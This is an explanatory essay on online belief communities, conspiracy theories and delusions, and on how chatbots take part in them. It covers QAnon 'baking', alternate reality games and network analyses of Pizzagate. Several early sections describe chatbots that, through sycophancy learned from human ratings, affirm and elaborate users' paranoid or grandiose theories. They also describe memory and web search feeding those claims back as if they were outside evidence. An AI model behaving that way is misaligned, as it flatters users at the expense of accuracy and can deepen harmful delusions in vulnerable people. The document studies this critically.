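# Language models as participants in self-reinforcing online belief communities

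## What belief communities, delusions and chatbots are

A belief community is a group, usually online, whose members jointly produce, check and defend a shared account of the world. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to do some of that work. Suppose a forum member suspects the city of hiding the cause of a long power cut and posts the theory. One person replies with a photograph of a van outside the substation, another objects that the dates don't fit, and a third connects the van with a thread from last year. After two days the theory is longer, different and partly the work of the people who replied. A second member has the same suspicion but takes it to a chatbot first. Over a week, the chatbot supplies a timeline, a name for the scheme and replies to the likely objections. By the time the member posts the resulting eleven pages, they have had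 a week to get used to the theory, and no other person has questioned it.

Belief communities existed before chatbots. QAnon, whose followers interpreted cryptic posts signed "Q", developed without them. Spiralism, a quasi-religious set of ideas about AI awakening that has spread since 2025, consists largely of text that chatbots wrote.

### Belief communities, echo chambers and rumours

A belief is self-reinforcing when accepting it produces further apparent evidence for it. Once a forum accepts that vans matter, its members go out and photograph vans, which are common enough that they always find some. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen calls a social version of this "bootstrapped corroboration". Someone who thinks the Paleo diet is best gathers a circle of people who think so too, then treats their agreement as confirmation. That agreement should count for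 very little, because the way the circle was formed guaranteed it. Nguyen accepts that agreement based on trust can still carry weight. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but their agreement matters because they had good reasons to trust the specialists. The fault in a self-reinforcing belief is that members treat something the belief itself produced as independent evidence for it.

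People often use the more familiar term "echo chamber" for any place where they hear only agreement. Nguyen calls that an epistemic bubble and reserves "echo chamber" for a community whose members have come to distrust outsiders. Bringing in the missing facts can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen the beliefs of people in an echo chamber, because they already have an explanation of why outsiders would lie.

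Both terms describe whom people hear and trust, while "belief community" describes what they make together. The categories overlap heavily but not completely. Nguyen's main example of an echo chamber is the following of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Listeners who mostly get their account from one broadcaster are not a belief community. A forum that builds its own theory while still reading its critics is a belief community but not an echo chamber.

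Rumours are harder to separate because research on crises shows that they can involve joint work as well as passing information on. Material from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, defines a rumour as unofficial or unverified information that people pass through informal networks and that may turn out to be true, false or somewhere in between. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington has studied online rumours for nearly fifteen years, and her team's early work included the Twitter traffic after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. *From online rumors to participatory disinformation* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the researchers found crowds trying to piece together events from incomplete information, mostly with good intentions and sometimes with false results. Starbird now describes this as collective sensemaking, in which people fit the available information into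 frames they already hold, and she stresses that they are "also misled through faulty frames".

Rumours and belief communities are therefore better distinguished by how long they last. A rumour concerns one uncertain event and can fade once the uncertainty is resolved, whereas a belief community maintains an account of many events, which its members use to interpret new ones. Rumours add to this account, and members can work an ordinary accident into it within hours.

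### Conspiracy theories and delusions

*What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) defines a conspiracy theory as the belief that two or more people or groups have secretly worked together to bring something about, and that the matter is of public interest but not publicly known. The public-interest condition excludes friends planning a surprise party, who are conspirators in the dictionary sense. Conspiracy theories oppose the accepted version of events, which need not be the official one, since presidents and ministers spread conspiracy theories too. They describe harmful or forbidden acts and attribute large outcomes to a few people instead of to impersonal causes. People also share them to achieve social aims.

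Douglas and Sutton's definition doesn't require a conspiracy theory to be false, because people do conspire and researchers often have no better access to the evidence than anyone else. They do hold that conspiracy theories as a class are more prone to error than other beliefs. A secret plot leaves less evidence than a meeting with minutes, and a theory becomes less plausible as the number of supposed conspirators grows and years pass without a leak.

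Philosophers disagree over whether the term "conspiracy theory" should carry a judgement. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, distinguish a neutral usage, which covers any theory that explains events by a conspiracy, from a pejorative one, which requires a further defect such as insulation from counterevidence. Here the term means an explanation that attributes events to secret coordination by a few actors and that the available evidence does not support. A drawback of this definition is that a theory can lose the label when new documents come to light. But the worry about chatbots is that confidence may rise without evidence, and a neutral definition would group those cases with sound investigations of real plots.

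"Delusion" is a clinical term. The DSM-5, the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that are "not amenable to change" when the evidence conflicts with them. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 sets more conditions, starting with a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others", in the wording reproduced by CISMeF, a medical catalogue at Rouen University Hospital. The person must hold the belief with conviction, and experience or contrary evidence must change it only briefly or not at all. Other members of the person's culture or subculture must not ordinarily accept it, which excludes articles of religious faith.

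That last condition gives odd results online. If both forum members end up equally certain that the city sabotaged its own substation, the one who worked the theory out with other people has a subculture that accepts it, while the one who worked it out with a chatbot does not. Once the forum takes up the chatbot user's theory, the condition may no longer hold for that person, although neither the evidence nor their conviction has changed. A clinician would look at much more than this one condition. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, find a similar difficulty in beliefs about AI itself. They cite polling in which around 10% of adults believe that AI is already conscious, yet people who say so are often called deluded. They suggest that where a culture is this divided, it may make more sense to ask how a belief affects someone's life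 and wellbeing than to judge its content.

Social support is the usual way to tell conspiracy beliefs from delusions. The review *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?* reports that people with paranoid delusions usually stand alone in their conviction and almost always see themselves as the plot's only target, whereas conspiracy theorists have a group of like-minded people around them. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett accept that conspiracy beliefs have more social support, but deny that this shows anything wrong with the reasoning of a person with a delusion. Conspiracy believers also discount what most other people tell them, although they do so as a group. Some patients can also judge their own delusion quite well from an outsider's perspective. A man who believed that an impostor had replaced someone close to him said that he "would find it extremely hard to believe" the story if he had heard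 it from someone else.

Their argument, which may well be right, is about whether delusions on a single theme come from an abnormal malfunction. Delusions still differ from the beliefs of a community in whether other people share them. Chatbots alter that difference, because a person with an idea that nobody shares can now get replies at any hour that read as if somebody did.

The press popularised the label "AI psychosis" for cases of this sort, and no diagnostic manual recognises it. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out that the label describes the cases poorly. Psychosis also includes hallucinations and disorganised thinking, but the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, so some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions". The name also implies that the chatbot caused the illness. Press stories, single case reports and early observational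 data cannot establish that, since a person who is already falling ill may spend more time talking to a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues think a recognised category could prompt clinicians to ask new patients about chatbot use and would give researchers common criteria for counting cases, but they warn against turning a collection of anecdotes into a syndrome too early.

### How developers make a chatbot

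A language model first learns to predict text, in a phase called pre-training. The developer gives the model the opening of a document and has it predict what comes next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for its models: publicly available information on the internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The finished model's parameters reflect how words in those documents tend to go together. The model uses these parameters to produce text rather than looking up stored documents, although it can reproduce a passage nearly word for word if the passage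 recurs often enough.

The public internet text used to train language models includes forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a discussion means simulating the participants, with their goals, temperaments and writing styles. A model with enough of this training can continue a sceptic's text or a believer's, depending largely on the preceding words. For example, it will probably include a date in July 1969 when continuing the opening of an encyclopaedia article on the first Moon landing, but will probably add another post in the same vein when continuing a thread of twenty posts about suspicious shadows in the landing photographs.

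Such a model can already serve as a crude chatbot. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, inserts the user's question, and has the model write the assistant's next line. A second phase, post-training, improves those lines. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the parameters again, making the kinds of responses people rated highly more likely. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not. Au Yeung and colleagues, like many others, see this preference as the source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate its user at the expense of accuracy.

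The assistant in these dialogues is a persona, the character a language model plays in a conversation. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, compare the model to an author and the persona to a character in the author's story. The comparison explains why a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody had trained it to say that it wore clothes, but most of the characters in its training text were human and did. How much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona accounts for is an open question, and Marks and colleagues allow that the underlying model may have goals that the character does not.

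The same model can adopt many personas, and a user can bring out a different one by describing it or by talking in a certain way for long enough. A user who reports that a chatbot has "awakened" has seen its persona change, which is weak evidence that the model itself has changed.

### What a chatbot works from when it answers

The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people chat. Everything specific to a conversation reaches the model through its context, the text that the software gives it each time it writes a reply. The context begins with the developer's standing instructions and includes the conversation so far, though the software sometimes cuts or summarises the older parts. A theory that the user stated as fact on the first evening may still be in the context on the fifth, along with every reply that built on it, and the model continues from all of it.

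Two other kinds of text can enter the model's input. The first is memory, which consists of notes on a user or material from earlier chats that the software stores and inserts into later ones. Pollak and colleagues date the arrival of memory across chats in ChatGPT to April 2025. Before then, a new chat started with no information about the user's theory, but memory can now carry the theory over. The second is web search, which many chatbots can use to add passages from the pages they find. If those pages come from the forum where the user has been posting, the user's own claims come back looking like an outside source, which is a less direct form of bootstrapped corroboration.

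Language models can affect a belief community through conversation with believers or through training on what believers write. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the most damaging form of conversation, in which a person offers a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it and sometimes helps develop it. Conversation affects one person at first and reaches the community only if that person posts the result. Training can affect everyone who uses the resulting model, including people who have never visited the community's forum, but only after the developer has collected the text and trained on it. Web search belongs with conversation, because adding a page to the context doesn't change the model's parameters.

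Pollak and colleagues connect the two. People absorbed in a new framework often feel driven to write about it, chatbots help them write far more, and the most widely shared pieces are the most likely to end up in later models' training data. They don't estimate how much of this text enters the training data or how far it shifts a model's answers. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so the second forum member's week of evening conversations could become training text even if the eleven pages were never posted.

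## How alternate reality games and QAnon build a story together

Groups of strangers were assembling long, detailed stories online from scattered clues years before chatbots could draft them. Some were playing alternate reality games (ARGs), which take place across real websites, phones and places. Players jointly piece together a story, and the makers never admit that it is a game. QAnon's followers later worked in much the same way on a story they believed was true. Several ARG designers recognised the method and wrote about it.

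### How an ARG works

The first ARG, The Beast, began in early 2001 with a credit on the poster for Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* that listed Jeanine Salla as "Sentient Machine Therapist". Someone with the username ClaviusBase wrote to the film news site Ain't It Cool News and suggested searching for her name on Google. According to Adrian Hon's *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* (2020), the search led to a network of more than twenty fictional sites and phone numbers, many of them set in the 22nd century. The sites had 25 million hits by the end of the day. Microsoft had developed the game to promote the film, and the designers later more or less admitted that they had sent the tip.

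The plot was about the suspicious death of a man called Evan Chan. To follow it, players had to decode messages in lute tablature, collect clues from newspaper and television adverts, and notice that a mark on an image matched part of John Hancock's signature on the Declaration of Independence. The designers were counting on the fact that nobody was likely to manage all of this alone. Dan Hon writes in *QAnon looks like an alternate reality game* (2020) that they bet thousands of people exploring the mystery at once would find a way to coordinate. He and his brother Adrian were among the volunteers who moderated the players' forums. About six thousand people played intensively. Many others followed the written guides, and Adrian Hon's grew to the length of a novel.

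The main mailing list, Cloudmakers, soon carried hundreds of posts a day. Its moderators asked members to label each post by type, including "SPEC" for speculation, so that members could speculate freely and others could skip those posts. Adrian Hon thinks that communities without a rule like this fill up with guesses, because guessing is easier and more fun than research. Members then repeat and polish a guess until people take it for fact.

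The brothers then made their own ARG, Perplex City. They launched it in 2005 and funded it by selling puzzle cards. The 256 cards led to a buried treasure worth $200,000. In one chain of puzzles, players found triplets of letters hidden on the cards and converted them by arithmetic into the four bases of DNA. They read the bases as amino acids and the amino acids as letters, which spelled "Duke of Burgundy", the name of a butterfly. Players narrowed down the site by combining the butterfly's habitat with a map of Jurassic rock spread over fourteen other cards. Adrian Hon liked such convoluted sequences because he could release extra clues when players got stuck, whereas he couldn't make an easy puzzle harder.

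Players still took too long or became convinced that a wrong answer was right, and some puzzles were broken and had no solution. The makers of an ordinary video game would issue a correction, but ARG designers followed a rule called "This Is Not a Game", under which nobody running the game could step outside the story. They couldn't announce a mistake, and even quietly editing a website would give them away. Hon's team instead wrote new storylines around the mistakes, and told one another "It's like we did it on purpose" when a repair came out especially well.

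Josh Fialkov, a writer on the web series and ARG Lonelygirl15, told Hon how fans had explained away a filming mistake. A production assistant strayed into the background of a shot, and nobody on the crew noticed. Fans decided that the character in the foreground was in danger. When the writers later revealed that she was one of the villains, fans cited the same footage as proof that she had been working with the others all along. Such misreadings do little harm in a game, because the writers decide what is true in the story and can make a wrong guess right.

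### From a drop to a proof

QAnon began on 28 October 2017 on 4chan, an anonymous message board that deletes its posts after a while. A user signing as "Q" claimed to be a government insider with a high security clearance and said that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of satanic paedophiles who controlled the government. Q soon moved to a similar board, 8chan, which went offline in 2019 and came back as 8kun. Followers call each of Q's posts a "drop". The drops are full of abbreviations, strings of letters and open questions. Followers treated these as "crumbs" that "bakers" could make into "bread", their word for worthy research.

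The most detailed study of baking is *The Construction of Alternative Facts*, a conference paper by Alice Marwick and William Partin of the University of North Carolina (Marwick and Partin, 2020). They spent long periods in 20 QAnon Facebook groups, monitored 8chan and its successors, and went through the bakers' archives. Hendrix (2022), in *Anti-Democratic "Participation"*, adds that the groups had between 276 and 22,186 members and that the researchers mostly kept silent, though they sometimes asked about a practice from a pseudonymous account. Marwick and Partin followed what sociologists call the symmetry principle, which means explaining false beliefs in the same way as true ones. They therefore studied how the group came to accept a claim and set aside the question of who was right.

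*QAnon shows that the age of alternative facts will not end with Trump*, a 2020 CJR article, follows how readers interpreted one drop. Drop 432 appeared on 8chan on 22 December 2017, and readers noticed that the word "missile" lacked an "i". One suggestion was that it stood for "Miss Lee", meaning Euna Lee, an American reporter whom North Korea had captured in 2009. Another was that somebody had taken over a missile in mid-flight. Others looked up the Air Force terms "splash" and "fox three", compared a photograph of a supposed launch with Google Maps, or searched flight trackers and aviation incident logs.

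The bakers also dismissed information from a Vice article because they thought the magazine too left-wing, and they considered the blogger Kevin Annett too much of a conspiracy theorist to cite in serious research. According to a summary of Marwick and Partin's later article, *Constructing Alternative Facts*, they rejected interpretations that contradicted what the community already held to be established. This is real checking and takes effort, but it mostly tests new claims against the existing account. The bakers would have immediately rejected an interpretation in which there was no cabal, however good the evidence for it, while a false one that fitted the account had a fair chance of surviving.

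A reading could become bread in three ways. Q sometimes returned to the thread and approved it, as Q did for the person who had found the Air Force glossary. More often, a volunteer closed a full thread with a summary and a list of "notables", the posts that volunteer found interesting, and later bakers read the list instead of several thousand posts. In other cases, somebody put the pieces together in a video, an e-book or a collage of screenshots joined by red arrows. Such a collage could settle the meaning of a drop for everyone who saw it on social media, even if people in the original thread had never agreed on it. Marwick and Partin call this narrowing from wild speculation to one cohesive narrative "interpretive closure". Other researchers have tried to measure how well such narratives hold together.

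The finished product is a proof, meant to show that Q is authentic and that the drops explain or predict events. The proof for drop 432 was a collage titled "Rogue Missile Attack Intercepted". Its makers combined six drops from 2017 and 2018 with other material and argued that somebody had fired a missile at Air Force One in June 2018 and that others had stopped it at the last second, which would mean Q had warned of the attack six months earlier.

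The match is weak evidence because the bakers chose the event after it had supposedly happened, and then chose drops to fit it. A thousand drops can form more than a million billion different sets of six, and the drops are so vague that some set will seem to match almost any event. A prediction is meaningful only if people fix its meaning beforehand, and in December 2017 the proposed meanings had ranged from a hijacked missile to a journalist.

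For the bakers, though, the proof counted as a success for Q, and they approached the next drop with more confidence and more material. Some also used what Marwick and Partin call the "Q Clock", a chart of drops and dates on a clock face. By 2020 followers had accepted so many claims that ordinary things could look sinister to them. When they accused the furniture retailer Wayfair of selling trafficked children under the guise of overpriced cabinets, they already believed that a worldwide trade in children existed and that its members spoke in code. Someone without those beliefs would have had no reason to connect the cabinets' prices with trafficking.

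### The text and its author

In all this work, bakers assumed that they knew which posts came from Q and that Q was one person, but neither was easy to establish on an anonymous board. Users could show that a series of posts came from the same person only by using a tripcode, a short string that the software generates from a password. Followers built archive sites to save the drops before they vanished, and the operators of those sites decided which posts to include.

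Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2021), in *The Gospel According to Q*, collected the contents of six archive sites and found 4,961 different drops. They kept the 4,949 that appeared on at least five sites as a working canon. To measure how far the sites agreed, they treated each site as a judge who accepts or rejects a drop, and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the rate at which pairs of judges agree, and Pₑ is the rate expected if they accepted the same share of drops at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The six sites scored below 0. One of them, qmap.pub, closed in September 2020 and missed about the last 300 drops. Without it, the score rose to 0.24, which by convention counts as only "fair".

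These scores understate how much the archives agreed. All six sites carried the same 4,546 drops, about 92% of the total. Because each site included nearly everything, the paper's counts give an expected chance agreement (Pₑ) of roughly 97%, so a few hundred omissions are enough to bring kappa down to about zero. The site qanon.pub, which Reddit users linked to most in QAnon's early days, lacked 99 drops that the other five had. Papasavva and colleagues also found 299 posts under Q's tripcodes that no archive included, 247 of them from March 2018. That month, somebody had apparently cracked several of the passwords, and posters using two different tripcodes were accusing each other of being the fake Q. Most followers read the archives and not the boards, so they would have missed this dispute.

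The researchers also compared the writing under the five most-used tripcodes, counting words, characters, digits, punctuation and special characters and measuring the range of vocabulary. The tripcode that came into use on 8kun in late 2019 differed significantly from the other four on every measure, and they concluded that more than one person had probably written as Q. That is likely, but the test was rough. They did not account for a writer's style changing over time, and they assumed that each tripcode belonged to a single person, which is doubtful where others had cracked the password. A separate analysis by the firm OrphAnalytics, using an undisclosed method, also pointed to two authors.

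The drops gave bakers plenty of room to interpret. Nearly all of them (99%) scored above 0.5 for incoherence on Google's Perspective tool, which rates text from 0 to 1 on various qualities. They scored as far less coherent than ordinary posts on the same boards, but also as less toxic than typical posts on 4chan's politics board. Q seldom threatened anyone directly, and the researchers attribute the calls for violence to followers' interpretations and to people who used the drops for their own ends. The clipped style is easy enough that language models can copy it.

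### Connections people find for themselves

In *QAnon resembles the games I design* (Berkowitz, 2021), Reed Berkowitz, who designs games that players act out in real places, suggests why the results of baking were so hard to dislodge. He recalls an early game in which players had to find an easy clue in a basement. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The players were certain this was the puzzle, and they had picked up crowbars to open the wall before the staff stepped in. Psychologists call the tendency to see meaningful patterns in unrelated things apophenia. Berkowitz writes that in QAnon "Apophenia is the point," whereas game designers have to steer players away from it.

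He claims that people hold more firmly to a connection if somebody has led them to make it themselves: "when you 'figure it out yourself,' you own it." Q, for instance, wrote that the cabal's members gave themselves away by their symbols, and told followers to look for owls and horned skulls. Anyone who then went through a few hundred pictures of pop stars was sure to find some, because cattle skulls are common in music videos and rock singers often make the horns sign. Even a follower who doesn't believe any of it yet sees the next video a little differently. An outsider who says that the skull means nothing is now contradicting something the follower saw for themselves, as well as something Q wrote.

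This is a practitioner's observation, not an experiment. People who spend their evenings decoding drops may have been the most convinced to begin with, which would explain the same facts. The theory also covers only people who find things for themselves, and in QAnon they were a minority. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (Papasavva, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) draws on 152,315 posts from the main QAnon forum on Voat, a site like Reddit where many followers went after Reddit banned their groups in 2018. The forum had about 20,000 subscribers, but only 346 users started threads over four and a half months, and one user started nearly 23% of the threads. Voat restricted new members from starting threads, which accounts for some of this concentration.

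So most followers probably met QAnon as a finished story. Adrian Hon quotes Michael Andersen, who writes about ARGs and worries about this group. Andersen's concern is that ARG players live through the wild guesses and false starts and learn how a crowd can mislead itself, but people who watch a summary video see only the version in which everything fits. This is in tension with Berkowitz's point, because it implies that spectators are more vulnerable than players. Both could be right. A video with a red arrow can still leave viewers feeling that they spotted the link, and some go looking for more when told to "do your own research."

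### Does the comparison with a game hold?

Adrian Hon says QAnon "is not an ARG", although it "pushes the same buttons". An ARG has designers who know the answer, puzzles with real solutions, and an ending. Somebody was there to tell the players in Berkowitz's basement that they were wrong, but nobody could correct the bakers of drop 432, because there was no hidden plot to check their reading against. Berkowitz's games end with a reveal, at which the designers answer questions. Nobody had planned the "Storm", the day of mass arrests that Q had promised, but QAnon followers arrived at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 with their phones ready to film it.

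Because QAnon has no designer, it also lacks a practical limit that ARGs have. Players always get through an ARG's material faster than its writers can produce more, and the game stops when the money or the puzzles run out. This made cryptic messages a risk in Perplex City, since they sent players after their own theories while the timetable slipped. Q had no timetable, and followers who misread a drop made more QAnon. They had the whole internet to draw on, and if the page they needed to link two facts didn't exist, they could write it. Dan Hon mentions one ARG that worked a little like this, World Without Oil, in which players' contributions became part of the story. The absence of a solution therefore distinguishes QAnon from ARGs better than shared authorship does.

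Davies (2022), in *The Gamification of Conspiracy*, goes further than the designers and argues that QAnon began as an ARG. In 2016 and 2017, several supposed insiders had posted on 4chan's politics board under names such as FBI-Anon and White House Insider Anon, and regulars enjoyed playing along without believing them. Q looked like the next in the series. Davies also points to a March 2018 post by Q that included the lines "This is not a game" and "Learn to play the game." An experienced ARG player would read the first line as a hint that it was a game, while someone who had never heard of ARGs would read it as a plain denial, so the post fits either theory of Q's intentions.

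Davies accepts that nobody can be certain of Q's intentions, and he relies heavily on journalism and on what other game designers have said. His evidence is stronger on how early readers took the posts than on why somebody wrote them. Adrian Hon notes another similarity, though he stops short of saying that Q ran a game. ARG designers often join their own forums under false names to drop hints, and experienced players expect it. Users of 4chan and 8chan often pose as different people and argue with themselves, but Hon doubts that QAnon's more casual followers knew this. They may sometimes have mistaken one person's posts for several people reaching the same conclusion.

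Other writers prefer labels such as transmedia storytelling, in which a single story unfolds across several media and fans fill in the gaps, as they do with Star Wars or Harry Potter. Davies reports several such comparisons. Marwick and Partin found in QAnon the same habits that scholars had once admired in fan communities, including close reading, friendly criticism and help for newcomers, and they call it a "dark participatory culture". This describes baking better than "game" does, because fans can carry on without a solution. Unlike QAnon believers, though, Harry Potter fans know that their story is fiction.

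Political accounts of QAnon start from its purpose. Davies quotes the writer Daniel Morrison, who finds it "functionally indistinguishable from a professional campaign" for Trump, and Marwick told Hendrix that supporters really want Christian nationalism. *Authoritarian Politics and Conspiracy Fictions* combines politics with fiction and treats QAnon as a "conspiracy story" that lets people express grievances they could not otherwise voice. Unlike any ARG, QAnon had links to at least 25 congressional candidates on the ballot in 2020, and two of its public supporters won seats. The political account explains why the villains were Democrats and why conservative media took an interest, but it explains less about why people would spend a Friday night on a missing "i". The game designers are most useful on that last question.

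### Playing and believing

Readers on 4chan at first thought Q might be a LARP (live action role-play), which on the boards means someone pretending to be what they are not. In *A God-Tier LARP?*, De Zeeuw and Gekker (2023) ask how posts received this way could lead to a movement that took part in storming the Capitol. They call the process "conspiracy fictioning", a kind of joint play that builds up a conspiracy narrative until it has real influence. They connect it with the older idea of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself real.

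Berkowitz describes an incident in California that shows how this can happen. Followers decoded a tweet by James Comey, the former FBI director, and concluded that somebody was planning a staged attack on a charter school's fundraising festival. They rang the school, the police and the FBI. The organisers cancelled, partly for fear that believers would turn up to guard the event, and the followers could feel that they had saved the children. Unlike the dieters in Nguyen's example of bootstrapped corroboration, who got only agreement out of their belief, these followers got a real festival cancelled. Their belief still did not produce an attacker. The phone calls would have had the same effect even if whoever first decoded the tweet had been joking.

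A community can go from mostly playing to mostly believing without anyone changing their mind, because new members arrive who never knew it as a game. Davies's history suggests that this happened with QAnon, at least in part. In November 2017 two 4chan moderators approached YouTubers to bring Q to a larger audience, and the story then spread through Facebook to older users who knew nothing of the board's jokes and took it as real.

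Some players do seem to confuse the game with real life. Dan Hon remembers players of The Beast who looked up the owner of a website and telephoned them or went to their house, and moderators who had to tell them that this wasn't part of the game. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came a few months after The Beast ended, and some Cloudmakers wanted to solve those too. Dan Hon calls them a vocal minority and Adrian Hon remembers a small number of posters, but they agree that the moderators quickly stopped it. In 2013 a Reddit group with hardly any moderation tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers and named the wrong people. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that players' ability to tell the game from reality depends partly on whether somebody in the group is willing to say that the game is over.

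QAnon's followers also discussed the possibility that Q was a pretence, or "LARP". In the Voat study, Papasavva and colleagues trained a program to place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. On the QAnon forum, the nearest word to "q" was "anons", with a similarity of 0.679, and the second nearest was "larp", at 0.594. The researchers read this as a sign of dissent even among the devoted. It may be, but the method shows only that the words appeared in similar contexts. A follower who wrote that Q is no LARP, or who complained about a LARP pretending to be Q, would raise the similarity just as a sceptic would, so the result doesn't show what members thought of the possibility.

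Philosophers have argued over whether conspiracy theorists believe their theories. In *Conspiracy Stories*, Munro and Rini (2025) review the case that many of them only imagine or pretend. They react surprisingly little to evidence, they retreat to "just asking questions" when pressed, and few act as one would expect if they had discovered a child-trafficking ring. But a few do act. A man took a gun into the restaurant at the centre of Pizzagate, the child-abuse theory that QAnon absorbed. Followers of Romana Didulo, a QAnon-inspired influencer who claims to be Queen of Canada, stopped paying their electricity and water bills after she declared both free, and the companies cut them off. Others fall in between, such as the 16% in a 2020 poll who said that parts of QAnon were true.

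Munro and Rini conclude that the members share a practice of telling a good story together, not a single state of mind, and that each member decides how much truth matters. This seems right for QAnon, and it explains why sincerity matters less for understanding the group than for judging a person. Bakers could build on a collage even though they couldn't tell whether its maker believed in it.

### QAnon in 2026

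Q's posts had gradually stopped by the time of the Capitol attack, and the large platforms removed many of the accounts that discussed them. According to Brandeis University's *Code Words and Crumbs*, some followers began to suspect that they had been deceived. Others moved to Parler, Gab or Telegram and used old drops to work out new dates for the Storm. QAnon could continue without new drops because, as Selcer writes in *The Art of Baking*, it had long consisted of many subcultures that did not need to agree with one another, formed around influencers who acted as lead interpreters. By January 2026, Baća's *Into the Conspiracist Zeitgeist* treated QAnon less as a single wild theory than as a symptom of an ideological crisis, in a period when conspiracy theories had moved from the fringes into the mainstream.

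## What makes a conspiracy narrative coherent

QAnon's later subcultures did not need to agree with one another for followers to treat QAnon as one story. Whether that story was coherent depends on what "coherent" means. The claim that language models "amplify coherence" is not testable unless it specifies which kind of coherence they amplify.

A narrative is more connected when more of its parts are linked to one another. A list of unsolved burglaries in one town has almost no connectedness until somebody suggests that a single gang committed them all. The collage about a missile fired at Air Force One was highly connected because the bakers tied six drops to one supposed event.

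A narrative is logically consistent if all its parts can be true together. The burglaries meet this condition whether or not they are linked. Two popular theories about Princess Diana contradict each other, because she cannot have been assassinated in Paris in 1997 and also have faked her death that night.

The two Diana theories nevertheless share a third kind of coherence, which is fit with an overarching belief. Both fit the belief that the authorities lied about what happened in Paris. Two claims can therefore fit the same belief and still contradict each other. A good detective novel has all three kinds of coherence, so none of them is a test of truth.

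### Pizzagate and Bridgegate as networks

Connectedness is hard to measure in a story that nobody tells from beginning to end. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) describes software that reconstructs such a story from fragments. The researchers tested it on 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate and 385 news reports about a real conspiracy, Bridgegate. In September 2013, aides of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, and their allies at the Port Authority closed toll lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish the mayor of Fort Lee, who had refused to endorse Christie. They claimed the closures were for a traffic study.

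The software first breaks each sentence into short statements that relate one actor (a person, place or thing) to another. A sentence about emails stolen from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's campaign, yields "emails, stolen from, John Podesta" and "John Podesta, is, chair of Clinton campaign". Where possible, the software replaces pronouns with the names they stand for.

It then merges different names for the same actor, so that "Hillary" and "Clinton" become one node in a graph, and splits off phrases with a distinct meaning, such as those about the Clinton Foundation. Two nodes get a link if sentences relate them, and the link's label comes from the verbs most typical of that pair. Each verb v receives the score

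ln(P_pair(v) / P_corpus(v))

where P_pair is the verb's share of all verbs in sentences that mention both actors, and P_corpus is its share in the whole collection. A verb like "has", which is common everywhere, scores about 0, and one that is ten times as common between the two actors as elsewhere scores about 2.3.

The last step is to find clusters, groups of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. The clustering method gives slightly different answers each time, so the researchers ran it repeatedly and kept together the nodes that it grouped in at least 70% of runs. As a check, they compared their graphs with *New York Times* diagrams of the two affairs. The software found every actor in the diagrams and about 83% of the relations.

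Pizzagate's main clusters came from four largely unrelated areas: Democratic politics, the Podesta family, casual dining, and child trafficking and Satanism. Believers connected them through "hidden knowledge", their own reading of Podesta's emails, which WikiLeaks had published. When Tangherlini and colleagues deleted the WikiLeaks nodes and their links, the graph split into separate pieces. The Bridgegate graph stayed connected even without Bridget Anne Kelly, one of the main conspirators, because the people involved already knew one another through New Jersey politics.

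Bridgegate was also better connected, with an average of 72 links per node against Pizzagate's 36, so a high number of links is not a sign of fiction. Unlike Bridgegate's, the links between Pizzagate's areas all depended on a strained interpretation of one source. Pizzagate's cast was complete after about a month, while reporters and courts kept adding people to Bridgegate for years.

The researchers accept that two cases cannot establish a general rule. They also compared a forum with newspapers, whose reporters had presumably discarded most of the speculation before publishing. Some real conspiracies also cross unrelated areas. In the Iran–Contra affair, American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Dependence on a single interpreted source looks like a better warning sign than links between unrelated areas.

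### People who accept contradictory theories

Research on logical consistency has mostly studied believers rather than texts. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) found that the more strongly their 137 participants believed Princess Diana had faked her death, the more strongly they also believed she had been murdered. Among the 102 people in a second group, belief that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound correlated with belief that he was still alive. Both bin Laden theories also correlated with the view that the authorities were covering something up, so the researchers concluded that people accept each theory because it fits that view. According to Reason's *This Just In*, the result became a staple of popular writing about conspiracy theories.

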